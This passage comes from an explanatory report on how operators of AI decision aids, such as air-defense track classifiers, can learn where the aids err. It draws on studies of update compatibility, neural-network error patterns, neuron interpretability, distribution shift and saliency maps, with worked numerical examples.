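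Such statements describe what the helper does, not when it errs. But the players already had the task knowledge that Chen and colleagues consider necessary, because anyone who plays StarCraft knows that marines should shoot at an approaching enemy. So once players knew what made the helper walk forward without shooting, they knew when it failed.

Druce and colleagues measured participants' beliefs and scores when they played alone, when they played with the helper, and after they had seen explanations. Beliefs and joint performance improved with the explanations, and they found no evidence of a significant improvement without them. Players became better at choosing when to hand over a squad, and they also found ways to prevent failures. A player who knew the rule above could position units to draw enemies out of the bottom left quadrant and then let the helper fight. An operator who knows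 an error condition can sometimes prevent errors too, for example by asking a friendly pilot to change heading.

The paper is a summary and refers readers elsewhere for the full results. It does not give the number of participants or the size of the improvement, or say clearly whether a comparison group kept playing without explanations. If everyone saw the explanations last, practice could account for part of the gain. Charles River Analytics, which led the work, repeats the finding in *From Tools to Trusted Teammates*, also without numbers. The study is good evidence that people can learn and use a strange error condition, but it does not show how many people will.

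Two earlier studies by the same company had more disappointing results. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021), 18 people watched agents play the arcade game Amidar, and only some of the people received explanations. Average acceptance was 4.02 out of 5 with explanations and 2.67 without, but people who saw explanations were only slightly better at predicting from 36 still frames how well the agents would do. Charles River Analytics then had 22 people classify images of pedestrians with help from a machine-learning system. Explanations again raised trust and acceptance but did not help people predict the system's behavior.

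The StarCraft result may have been better because the researchers had planted short rules for participants to find. The Amidar agent played well in familiar situations but badly after small changes to the game, such as the removal of an enemy. The researchers concluded that it had memorized good moves and had no general strategy to explain. Their first attempt with StarCraft also had limited success, and they decided that the helper was too complicated for anyone without a background in AI to learn in the hour or so available.

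But the final study also gave participants much more help. An experimenter led them through the interface, had them read explanations aloud and reflect on them, and showed them contrasting examples of good and bad play. The results therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from the short rules rather than the coaching.

### When an update moves the errors

An operator's knowledge of an aid's errors applies to a particular version of the aid. Engineers may retrain a learned classifier whenever they have more data, and the new version may err on different cases. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor using a program that predicts which patients will return to hospital. The program is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients. Because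 the doctor still trusts the program on these patients, the doctor is now more likely to make mistakes with them.

To measure this effect, they define a compatibility score. Let h₁ be the old version and h₂ the new one:

C(h₁, h₂) = cases that both versions get right / cases that h₁ gets right

The score is 1 if the new version is right on every case the old version got right, and 0 if it is wrong on all of them.

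A score close to 1 can still hide a lot of damage. Suppose an aid is right on 80 of 100 tracks, and an operator has learned to recognize the other 20. With the payoffs from the game, the operator accepts the 80, checks the 20 and earns 320 cents. An update then raises accuracy to 85 in one of two ways:

| | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
|---|---|---|
| Old successes that the new version gets right | 80 of 80 | 65 of 80 |
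| Old errors that the new version gets right | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Compatibility score | 1 | 0.81 |
| Earnings if the operator keeps the old habits | 320 cents | 20 cents |
| Earnings if the operator learns the new errors | 340 cents | 340 cents |

The compatible update does no harm even if the operator never hears about it. The incompatible one eliminates almost all of the operator's earnings until the operator relearns the errors, because the operator now accepts 15 wrong recommendations and checks 20 correct ones. After relearning, the operator earns 20 cents more per 100 tracks than before the update. If relearning took 100 tracks and the operator kept the old habits throughout, the operator would need another 1,500 tracks to make up the loss.

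Bansal and colleagues tested this with the assembly-line game. Workers labeled 150 objects, and at the 75th the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group, the error condition stayed the same. A second group got a compatible update, which narrowed the condition, for example from "blue ∧ square" to "small ∧ blue ∧ square", and so added no errors. A third group got an incompatible update, with a three-literal condition that did add errors. Compatible updates improved performance, but workers with the incompatible update did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin. Their scores dropped and then settled again as they relearned the errors.

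Ordinary training gives no assurance of compatibility. The researchers trained one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, for three tasks: predicting whether a convict would reoffend, whether a borrower would fail to repay and whether a patient would die in hospital. They used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and a basic neural network. Performance in the table is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing:

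| Task | Classifier | Old performance | New performance | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Hospital deaths | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Hospital deaths | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

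All six updates improved performance, but each got wrong at least 24% of the cases that the old version had right. The lowest score, 0.40, means that the new version got 60% of those cases wrong. Such a version can be more accurate overall only if the old one was right on less than 62.5% of all cases. The area under the curve, however, measures how well a classifier ranks cases, and it can rise even when the classifier makes more wrong decisions. A developer who reports only this measure may therefore call an update an improvement even though the operator will find it worse.

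The proposed remedy is to penalize new errors during training. A standard training procedure minimizes a loss, which for each example is L = −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call dissonance:

loss = L + λD, where D = L if the old version was right on the example, and D = 0 otherwise

The developer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty. For an example that the old version got right, the loss L becomes (1 + λ)L, so with λ = 1, training counts that example twice. The researchers also tried penalties that pushed the new classifier to copy the old one's probabilities, but these worked less well because the old classifier was less accurate and its probabilities were less reliable.

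Raising λ improved compatibility with little loss of performance up to a point, after which further gains required much larger losses. A developer can reduce the loss by guarding against new errors only in the cases where users trust the aid. If every crew has learned to check landing jets with silent transponders, a new error on one of those jets does less harm. Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible if it adds no errors where a particular user trusts the aid. They note that developers may find it too hard to track every user's mental model. Tracking would be easier for an army that taught all its crews the same error condition, since it would know roughly which cases they trusted.

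The alternative is to retrain the operators. With a rule-based aid, this can be as simple as telling them which condition changed. Bansal and colleagues warn that it is often impossible to summarize a change to a learned classifier in terms people understand, and that frequent updates would mean frequent retraining.

Showing people examples of how an update changes a system's behavior can help them judge the update. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected an agent that collected colored balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each of five rounds, the system proposed a new version of the agent. Participants tended to assume that their feedback had helped, even though the researchers had told them that an update could make the agent worse. They judged updates best after watching the old and new versions side by side on a board where the two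 scored most differently, rather than on a random board or the one they had just corrected.

A developer could similarly show crews tracks of known identity on which the old and new versions of a classification aid disagree. However, Solomon and colleagues asked participants to judge which version was better, while an operator who has to use the new version also needs to know where it makes errors.

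## Why a neural network's errors seldom reduce to a short rule

The errors in the assembly-line game and the StarCraft study had short descriptions because researchers had introduced them deliberately. Nobody designs the errors of an ordinary trained network, so a person may not be able to describe them in a few words.

### From measurements to a class

A neural network is a chain of small calculations called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (the weights), adds up the results and, in a common design, replaces a negative total with zero:

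a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is one more adjustable number and a is the neuron's output. The first layer of neurons takes in the measurements of a track, and each later layer takes in the outputs of the layer before it. The last layer produces a score for each class, and the aid shows the class with the highest score. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights by small amounts.

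Even a small network, with 50 measurements, two layers of 100 neurons and three classes, has 15,300 weights. An engineer can print them all and recalculate any answer by hand, but the calculation is very long. For a given track, some neurons output zero. As long as the same neurons stay at zero, each class's score is a weighted sum of the 50 measurements, which somebody could write down as a rule. But a slightly different track may switch a neuron on or off, and then a different sum applies. The 200 neurons have 2²⁰⁰ on-off combinations, a 61-digit number. Most never occur, but each one that does has its own formula.

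Training also tends to remove the errors that would be easiest to describe. Suppose the network initially misclassifies every jet that descends toward the runway, and the training examples include many such jets. These errors all push the weights in the same direction, so training soon corrects them. An error on a single unusual jet has much less influence and may remain.

This only works for cases that the training examples cover and label correctly. If the engineers collected no examples of landing jets, the network might misclassify all of them, and an instructor could describe that error in one sentence. Learned classifiers can therefore make errors that fit a short rule, most likely where the training examples were missing or misleading.

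### Errors that look random on the screen

The turning blades of a jet engine add a rapid flicker to the jet's radar echo. Suppose that a network relies on this flicker to tell jets from missiles, and that 100 jets descend toward the runway in a month. The radar has a clear view of the engine on 92 of them. On the other 8, the body of the jet hides the blades, the flicker is weak, and the network classifies the jet as a missile. For someone who could see the flicker, these errors would follow a perfect rule:

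P(error | descending to the runway, weak flicker) = 1

The operator sees only speed, height and heading, which may be the same for all 100 jets. The best the operator can learn is:

P(error | descending to the runway) = 0.08

The network's errors have a definite cause, but representation mismatch makes them look random to the operator, and more practice with the same screen would not change that.

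Adding the flicker to the screen would solve the problem in this example if the engineers knew it was the cause and the operators could read it. But a real network may combine flicker with dozens of other measurements in ways that have no name. Research on image classifiers gives some reason to expect this. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites studies finding that models trained to withstand small disturbances to an image still differ from people in which images they get wrong, even though such training might be expected to bring them closer to human vision. These models may not use human-like features unless engineers explicitly train them to.

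Some error patterns can be named, though. For *ImageNet X Understanding Model Mistakes with Factor of Variation Annotations* (2023), people labeled photographs from ImageNet, a popular test set for image classifiers, with factors such as the object's pose and size, the lighting, and whether something blocked the view. Several of these factors were associated with models' mistakes. Such associations are useful to developers improving the model, but they can be too weak for an operator to act on. For example, a classifier that errs on 8% of partly hidden objects and 1% of the rest is still right about 92% of the partly hidden ones.

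Another approach is to use a machine to find the pattern. Han and Zhang (2025), in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, trained a "mentor" network to predict when another network would misclassify an image. They say that understanding what mistakes such models make, and why, is still an open challenge. A mentor could mark tracks on an operator's screen that the classifier may have gotten wrong, but the operator would then also have to learn when the mentor errs.

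### What readable neurons would tell an operator

In late 2026, several researchers reported that the inside of a neural network is easier to understand than most of the field had believed. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons can be understood individually, whereas the older view was that a typical neuron mixes unrelated concepts. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image classifier were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary design improvements that kept the same size and training data. Counting positive and negative outputs separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in a modern language model have one main job.

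Two papers from November point to the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done in a fellowship program at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using a description, another model could distinguish a passage that would activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

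Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Even if every neuron in an air-defense network had a clear label, such as "engine flicker" or "steep descent", an operator who learned the labels would know much more about what the network responds to but still not know when it errs. Chen and colleagues explain that people cannot identify errors from a description of the decision boundary without also knowing about the task. An operator who knows the label "engine flicker", for example, would still need to learn separately that a jet's own body can hide its engine.

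There are also many neurons to consider at once. Shone and Dunlap found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons were generally related to the fact. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested how many neurons a language model needs for each token, or short piece of text, to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. As models grew, the share of neurons needed fell but the number rose, and the largest model in one family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. An operator with a minute to decide cannot read hundreds of neuron labels, even if each one is clear.

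Readable neurons would probably help developers first. The best-known "mixed" neuron responded to both cats and cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape they share. A developer who knows this can guess that the network will also make errors on other V-shaped objects, collect some and count the errors. If the guess is right, the developer can teach operators the pattern. An air-defense developer could do the same with flicker. The neuron's label would only suggest what to test, and the developer would learn about the 8 jets from the test.

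### Forty describable errors against twenty scattered ones

A network is often more accurate than the rules it replaces, which raises the question of how much it helps to be able to describe an aid's errors. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tracks, each an aircraft, a missile or a drone, a rule-based aid gets 40 wrong. These are exactly the tracks that meet a known condition, such as the landing jets with silent transponders. A network gets only 20 wrong. The pattern that best describes its errors is the descent to the runway, which covers 100 tracks and 8 of the errors. The other 12 errors are scattered over the remaining 900 tracks.

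The operator classifies tracks correctly 90% of the time without the aid. They use their own judgment on every track inside the pattern and accept the aid's answer everywhere else.

| | Rule-based aid | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Errors if the operator accepts everything | 40 | 20 |
| Tracks inside the pattern | 40 | 100 |
| Aid's errors inside the pattern | 40 | 8 |
| Aid's errors outside the pattern | 0 | 12 |
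| Operator's errors inside the pattern | 4 | 10 |
| Total errors with overriding | 4 | 22 |

Overriding the rule-based aid removes nine-tenths of its errors. Overriding the network corrects most of the 8 errors but makes about 9 of the 92 correct answers wrong, so total errors rise from 20 to 22. The rule-based aid, though less accurate on its own, ends up with fewer than a fifth as many errors as the network.

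To see how good the operator has to be, write q for the operator's accuracy inside the pattern. The total number of errors with overriding is

rule-based aid: 40(1 − q)

network: 12 + 100(1 − q)

Overriding the network reduces its errors only if 12 + 100(1 − q) is less than 20, which means q must be above 92%. This threshold equals the network's own accuracy inside the pattern, because overriding any aid inside a pattern reduces errors only if the operator is more accurate there than the aid. The rule-based aid is always wrong inside its condition, so any accuracy above zero is an improvement. For the rule-based aid and its operator to make fewer errors than the network working alone, 40(1 − q) must be less than 20, so q must be above 50%. An operator who knew that "missile" was wrong and tossed a coin between aircraft and drone would, on average, match the network's error count.

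An operator who could pick out all 20 of the network's errors would correct 18 of them and leave 2, compared with 4 errors with the rule-based aid. The network is therefore the better aid for an operator who knows its errors, but nobody can tell the operator what they are. A narrower pattern would recover part of the advantage. If the same 8 errors lay within a pattern of 20 tracks, an operator who was more than 60% accurate on those tracks would reduce the total number of errors, and one who was 90% accurate would reduce it from 20 to 14.

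Several assumptions favor the rule-based aid, including that it misclassifies every track that meets the four conditions and that all errors do equal harm. In the earlier version of the example, 10 real missiles also met the conditions. An operator who judged all 50 tracks afresh would make 5 errors instead of 40, but on average one of the 5 would be a missile that the aid had classified correctly. If missing a missile does much more harm than the other errors, this may be worse than following the aid. Likewise, overriding the network is worthwhile if each of its 8 errors does more than 1.25 times as much harm as each of the operator's 10.

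The calculation also assumes that the operator always recognizes the pattern, has time to judge every track inside it, and is as accurate there as anywhere else. Tracks that an aid misclassifies may also be hard for a person to classify. If the operator is right on only 60% of the landing jets, the rule-based aid ends up with 16 errors, which is still fewer than the network's 20, but the advantage is much smaller.

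### What people can foresee

The operator in this comparison uses a pattern that somebody else has described. Some experiments suggest that people can also sense when a network is likely to err without putting it into words, but none of these experiments tested military operators.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested people on images made to fool a neural-network classifier. The images look abstract to a person, but the classifier labels them as, say, a bagel or a pinwheel. In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 of these images, each with the classifier's label and another drawn at random from the rest of the set, and guessed which label the classifier had given. In this and seven further experiments, people could anticipate the classifier's answers. They had never studied the network, so they must have been using something in the images that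 the network also used.

In *When will AI misclassify?*, Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023) moved on to ordinary, unaltered photographs that fool many recognition systems. These are closer to what an operator would see. People could predict which photographs machines would misclassify and what the machines would mistake them for, even when the photographs appeared one at a time. The researchers suggest that people can sense how hard an image is to classify. This is encouraging because it would give operators some warning of an error without training on the aid.

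The skill has limits. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, made new fooling images that looked like television static but that two networks confidently assigned to familiar categories. People had to choose which of three images contained an object of a given category, and they agreed with the networks no more often than chance. They could not see what the networks were responding to in the static. Together, these experiments fit the idea of representation mismatch quite well, because people do well only when they can see the feature that misleads the network.

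A person who sees a photograph of a straw umbrella can guess that a machine might label it a broom, but the speed, height and heading of a radar track offer few such hints. The photographs were also ones that many systems misclassify, and errors peculiar to a single network may be harder to predict.

When errors are rare, an operator with good intuition can still be wrong about most of the answers they suspect. Suppose an operator senses 80% of the network's errors and wrongly suspects 20% of its correct answers. Of the 1,000 tracks, the operator would suspect 16 of the 20 errors and 196 of the 980 correct answers. Only 16 of the 212 suspicions, or 7.5%, would be justified, about the same as for the pattern near the runway. If the operator overrode all 212 answers and was right 90% of the time, total errors would rise from 20 to about 25. If there was time to check all 212 by a method that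 never failed, only 4 errors would remain. Intuition this good is therefore useful for choosing which tracks to check, but it is a poor reason to override the aid.

### What people learn from using an aid

Experience with a particular aid might add to this intuition, but the study of blood-vessel videos mentioned earlier, *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, is discouraging. Its 58 participants already knew the task from playing Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help with Alzheimer's research. The researchers simulated different versions of an assistant, all 75% accurate overall. Two versions were unbalanced, recognizing 95% of one kind of vessel and 55% of the other. Participants practiced on 40 videos and learned the right answer after each one. An unbalanced assistant made 9 of its 10 practice errors on the same kind of vessel, but most people who used one did not notice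 the imbalance.

Yet some participants were good at rejecting wrong advice. The researchers grouped participants by how accurate they had been without help:

| Group | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with assistant | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (16 people) | 51% | 67% | 36% | 23% |
| Middle (33 people) | 68% | 74% | 60% | 23% |
| High (9 people) | 88% | 88% | 80% | 9% |

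The best players could see for themselves whether the blood was flowing, so they did not need to know when the assistant erred, but they also gained nothing from it. The weakest players gained the most, although they accepted nearly two-thirds of its wrong advice and were still less accurate than the assistant alone.

Participants also accepted a smaller share of the assistant's wrong advice when its errors fell mainly on the cases they judged better themselves. On their own, they were better at recognizing flowing vessels than stalled ones. They accepted 32% of the wrong advice when the assistant mainly misjudged flowing vessels, compared with 52% when it mainly misjudged stalled ones. A developer who can't make a model's errors easy to describe might at least try to shift them to cases that operators judge well.

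*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found more evidence of learning, this time about real language models. In the study, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and math. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. Two-thirds of the workers then saw the true scores. The researchers had chosen AI models that performed about as well as the human partners on each topic.

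To analyze the estimates, they used item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats a score as depending on ability minus difficulty. In one version, the worker imagines that the partner has a single ability a, and in the other, a separate ability for each topic k:

single ability: score depends on a − d

ability by topic: score depends on aₖ − d

Here d is the difficulty of the question set. The second version predicted workers' estimates better, so workers learned that the AI was stronger on some topics than on others.

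By the last round, though, the workers' estimates for the different topics were still too close together, apparently anchored to the AI's average performance. Workers expected an AI that was good at one topic to be good at the others, and they expected this much more of AIs than of people, even though the human partners' actual scores varied in a similar way. They also started with high expectations of the AI. Workers who received no feedback thought that the AI would beat them by an average of 3 points out of 12, and that another person would beat them by 0.8. An operator with the same habits would overestimate a network's accuracy on the kinds of track it classifies poorly and underestimate it on the kinds it classifies well.

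Seeing more errors makes people more cautious. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where success paid 50 cents. The auction's rules made it best for people to bid what the chance was worth to them. The average bid was 27 cents after seeing one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

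Participants bid only 6 cents less after five errors than after one. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, and who did not mind risk, would have lowered their maximum bid by 20 cents, from 45 to 25. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so doubts about their own ability may explain part of this difference.

Anthis and colleagues had also expected errors on easy diagrams, being more surprising, to discourage people more than errors on hard ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, and the difference was not significant. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a tool that fails in ways a human would not, as long as they can tell where it fails. In this experiment the errors fell on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams, so a person could have learned either pattern. This is encouraging for operators, since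 a strange error condition need not deter them from using a useful aid. However, the result concerns how much people used the tool on average, so it does not show that they used it on the right diagrams.

People's overall impression of an aid can also depend on more than how often it errs. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) reports three experiments in which participants rated a supposed AI that highlighted people near railway tracks. Müller had drawn the highlights by hand. In the first experiment, 33 participants rated perfect detection 95 out of 100 on average. The average fell to 66 when the AI missed people who were hard to see, and to 54 when it missed people in plain sight. Participants thus made only a small allowance for difficulty.

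The position of the missed person made a bigger difference. When the person was hard to see, a miss right in front of the train brought the rating down to 36, while a miss far away and off the tracks left it at 82. Participants knew that the AI only detected people and could not judge danger. They may have been right to care about the consequences, but such a rating is a poor guide to where the next error will be. An air-defense crew that has seen one terrible error may likewise overestimate how often that kind of error occurs.

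### When the aid leaves familiar conditions

All of this assumes that the aid keeps making the same kinds of error. Under distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from those of training, a network can become much less accurate even though its weights haven't changed. A network trained on tracks over a desert will still assign a class to every track over the sea, and the symbols on the screen may look the same even when more of them are wrong.

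*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) reports a randomized experiment in which people relied on a machine-learning model more on data unlike its training data than on familiar data. Ideally, operators would notice the unfamiliar conditions and rely on the aid less. Making participants aware that the model might perform differently on different data reduced this over-reliance. Letting them see charts of the data and of the model's performance did not seem to help.

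One likely reason is that unfamiliar cases are hard for people as well. In the Stall Catchers study, the most common strategy, which 19 people described, was to consult or follow the assistant when they were unsure. This is sensible if the assistant does well on cases people find difficult. But under distribution shift, the same unfamiliar conditions may make the network less reliable and the operator less sure, and therefore more likely to follow it. Consistent with this, when Chen and colleagues removed the cues that let participants use their own intuitions about a task, participants agreed with the machine's answers more often.

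*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) compared familiar and unfamiliar cases in three tasks. People working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on familiar cases, and the gap was smaller on unfamiliar ones. The smaller gap does not necessarily mean that people noticed the shift, because the gap can shrink even if they behave in exactly the same way. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time alone and follows the aid on a random 70% of cases. If the aid is 85% accurate, the pair scores 77.5%, which is 7.5 points below the aid. If the aid's accuracy falls to 60%, the pair also scores 60% and the gap disappears.

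People who had their own information about each case did better. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* summarizes a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which found that child-welfare workers making real decisions were less likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation when a software fault had made the displayed risk score wrong. This fault resembles the false track that led to the loss of the F/A-18, though a faulty input is not quite the same as a shift in conditions. The workers could compare the score with what they knew about the family, whereas a Patriot crew with no working link to headquarters had little to compare its screen with.

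Operators could also try to detect a shift by counting errors, but this is slow when errors are rare. Suppose a network's error rate rises from 2% to 6%. In the next 50 tracks, the operator should expect three errors instead of one. But about one such run in five will by chance contain no more than one error, and the operator will see nothing unusual. Counting also requires finding out what each object really was. Even the trivia players in the study by Kelly and colleagues, who learned the true scores immediately, took four to six sets, or 48 to 72 questions, to settle on their estimates.

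The warning that worked for Chiang and Yin depends on someone knowing that conditions may have changed. When a battery moves from the desert to the coast, its crew knows and can be on guard. But if an enemy modifies its missiles, or a friendly air force begins to fly a new type of jet, the crew may have no reason to suspect that the network was not trained on anything like the track on the screen.

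## Saliency maps and whether they reveal errors

An operator who does not know that conditions have changed might still notice that a network is relying on the wrong part of its input. If an aid labels a distant object on camera a missile because of a cloud behind it, the operator has good reason to doubt the label. Developers offer saliency maps as a way to see what a network relies on. A saliency map is laid over the input and marks the regions credited with the network's output, often in colors from blue to red. For a radar track, the equivalent would be a list with one value per measurement, but the main user studies tested people on photographs.

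### How a map is made

The simplest map is the input gradient. For every pixel, it gives the rate at which the score of a class would change if that pixel changed slightly. If x is the image and S(x) is the score for the class, the map is

E(x) = ∂S / ∂x

Suppose a toy network has two inputs and computes the score S = 3x₁ − x₂. Its gradient is (3, −1), so raising the first input by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3, and raising the second by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1. A real network has a different formula for each on-off pattern of its neurons, and the gradient lists the weights in the formula that applies to the current image. For a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the gradient has about 150,000 weights, so software displays them as a picture.

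The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each input, not how much each input contributes to it. In the toy network, the gradient is (3, −1) whether x₁ is 0 or 100, although the first input adds nothing to the score in the first case and 300 in the second. Some methods therefore multiply the gradient by the input. Gradient maps also tend to look like static. SmoothGrad reduces this by adding random noise to many copies of the image and averaging their maps.

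Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used methods, starts from a late layer of the network. By that layer, a typical image network has turned the photograph into a stack of small grids called channels, and each channel records how strongly one learned feature is present in each part of the picture. The software then makes the map in four steps:

1. It runs the image through the network and records the value A of every channel k in every cell of the grid.
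2. It calculates the gradient of the class score with respect to each cell of a channel and averages these gradients to get one weight, α, for the channel.
3. It multiplies each channel by its weight and adds the channels together, cell by cell.
4. It replaces negative totals with zero and stretches the grid to the size of the photograph.

With N cells in the grid, the formulas are

αₖ = (1/N) × the sum over all cells of ∂S/∂Aₖ(cell)

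L(cell) = max(0, α₁A₁(cell) + α₂A₂(cell) + …)

Here is an invented example with a grid of four cells and two channels. The first channel responds to long thin shapes and has a weight of 0.5 for the class "missile". The second responds to wings and has a weight of −0.2.

| Cell | Thin shape | Wings | Weighted sum | Value in the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top right | 4 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
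| Bottom left | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The map colors the top right cell strongly and the top left cell faintly. It leaves both bottom cells blank, although one is empty sky and the other contains wings. The wings count against "missile", which would be useful for an operator to know.

The four weighted sums add up to 1.7. In the many networks that average each channel over the picture and then take a weighted sum, this total is the class score, apart from a constant. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, conclude that the map only rearranges evidence that the score already summarizes, so it is not an independent check on the score.

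### What a map leaves out

A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced the network's classification, but not which features of those parts mattered. If it marks an animal's ears, the network may have responded to their shape, color or fur texture. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) consider this the main reason maps sometimes fail to help people.

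Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that a saliency map cannot mark features of a whole picture, such as its contrast or brightness, even if they are what misled the network. They also found that maps were of almost no use when the network had overlooked an object, because the map was then nearly blank and gave no hint of what was missing.

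*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "Why a husky?" from "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" An operator usually wants an answer to the second question, which most saliency methods don't address. Tail fins may be good evidence for "missile", but they do little to help an operator rule out an aircraft if it would have them too.

Finally, a saliency map does not show whether the label is right. When a network mistakes a straw umbrella for a broom, the map may well highlight the straw, which is a sensible feature to use. To catch the error, the operator still has to know that the straw belongs to an umbrella.

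A saliency map may accurately reflect the network without helping people predict its output. Even a map that helps them predict the output may not help them reject wrong advice.

### Whether the map reflects the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests that became standard. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that stays the same cannot have depended on it. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. A map that looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels cannot show anything about how images and labels are really related.

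Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed substantially when the researchers randomized the network's weights. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps still showed a crisp bird. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced strikingly similar pictures. Such maps easily mislead people because the outline of a bird looks like a reasonable explanation for the label "bird".

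*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) made the conclusions about particular methods less certain by showing that the results of the weight test depend on the task. When the test used pictures built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed too.

Passing shows only that the map depends on what the network learned. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) compared Grad-CAM maps with radiologists' outlines of the cancer in 1,345 mammogram views. The brightest point of the map fell on or within 5 millimeters of the cancer in 58% of views of ordinary breasts but only 44% of views of dense breasts, where the classifiers were also less accurate. Differences in cancer type explained about half of this gap.

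Some of the maps that missed the cancer may have accurately shown what the classifier relied on. When Jaheen covered up the cancer, the classifiers' scores fell less in dense breasts, so the classifiers were relying less on the cancer there. A map ought to help a person catch an error when it correctly shows that the classifier relied on the wrong part of the image.

### Whether maps help people predict the network

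Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would recognize a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs. For each photograph, participants first saw 12 similar ones with the network's answers, including three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these 12. Nobody saw a map for the new photograph, since that could have given away the answer.

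Participants predicted correctly 60.7% of the time with maps and 55.1% without, a difference that was just significant (p = 0.045). Both figures are below the 71% that someone would have scored by answering "yes" every time, since the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs.

Participants in all groups were much worse at predicting the network's errors than its correct answers. They predicted 79.4% of its correct answers, but 46.9% of its false reports and 36.7% of its misses. (The paper's conclusion gives somewhat different figures for the errors, also below 50%.) They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%. The study wasn't designed to compare types of error, so the exact figures should be given little weight. Still, an operator who overestimated the network in this way would often trust it when it was wrong.

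The maps did change which features participants thought the network used. Among participants who saw maps, 84% of the features mentioned were parts of the animal, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% among those who did not. Participants without maps more often mentioned the background or the colors. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that maps may draw attention away from properties that matter but have no location in the image.

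Colin and colleagues found a much larger benefit on some tasks. They recruited 1,150 online workers and analyzed about 240 for each of three tasks, all with two classes. Workers studied five images with the network's answers, with or without maps, and then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. They did this three times. The table shows how often they were right in the last round, for two of the six kinds of map:

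| Task | No map | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62.9% | 84.1% | 78.0% |
| Two families of leaves | 78.6% | 82.4% | 86.3% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8% | 54.1% | 61.4% |

Over the three rounds, both maps were significantly better than no map for the huskies and wolves, but only SmoothGrad was significantly better for the leaves. No kind of map helped with the foxes. Another group saw maps unrelated to the network, which did not help on any task, so the benefit did not come simply from having more to look at.

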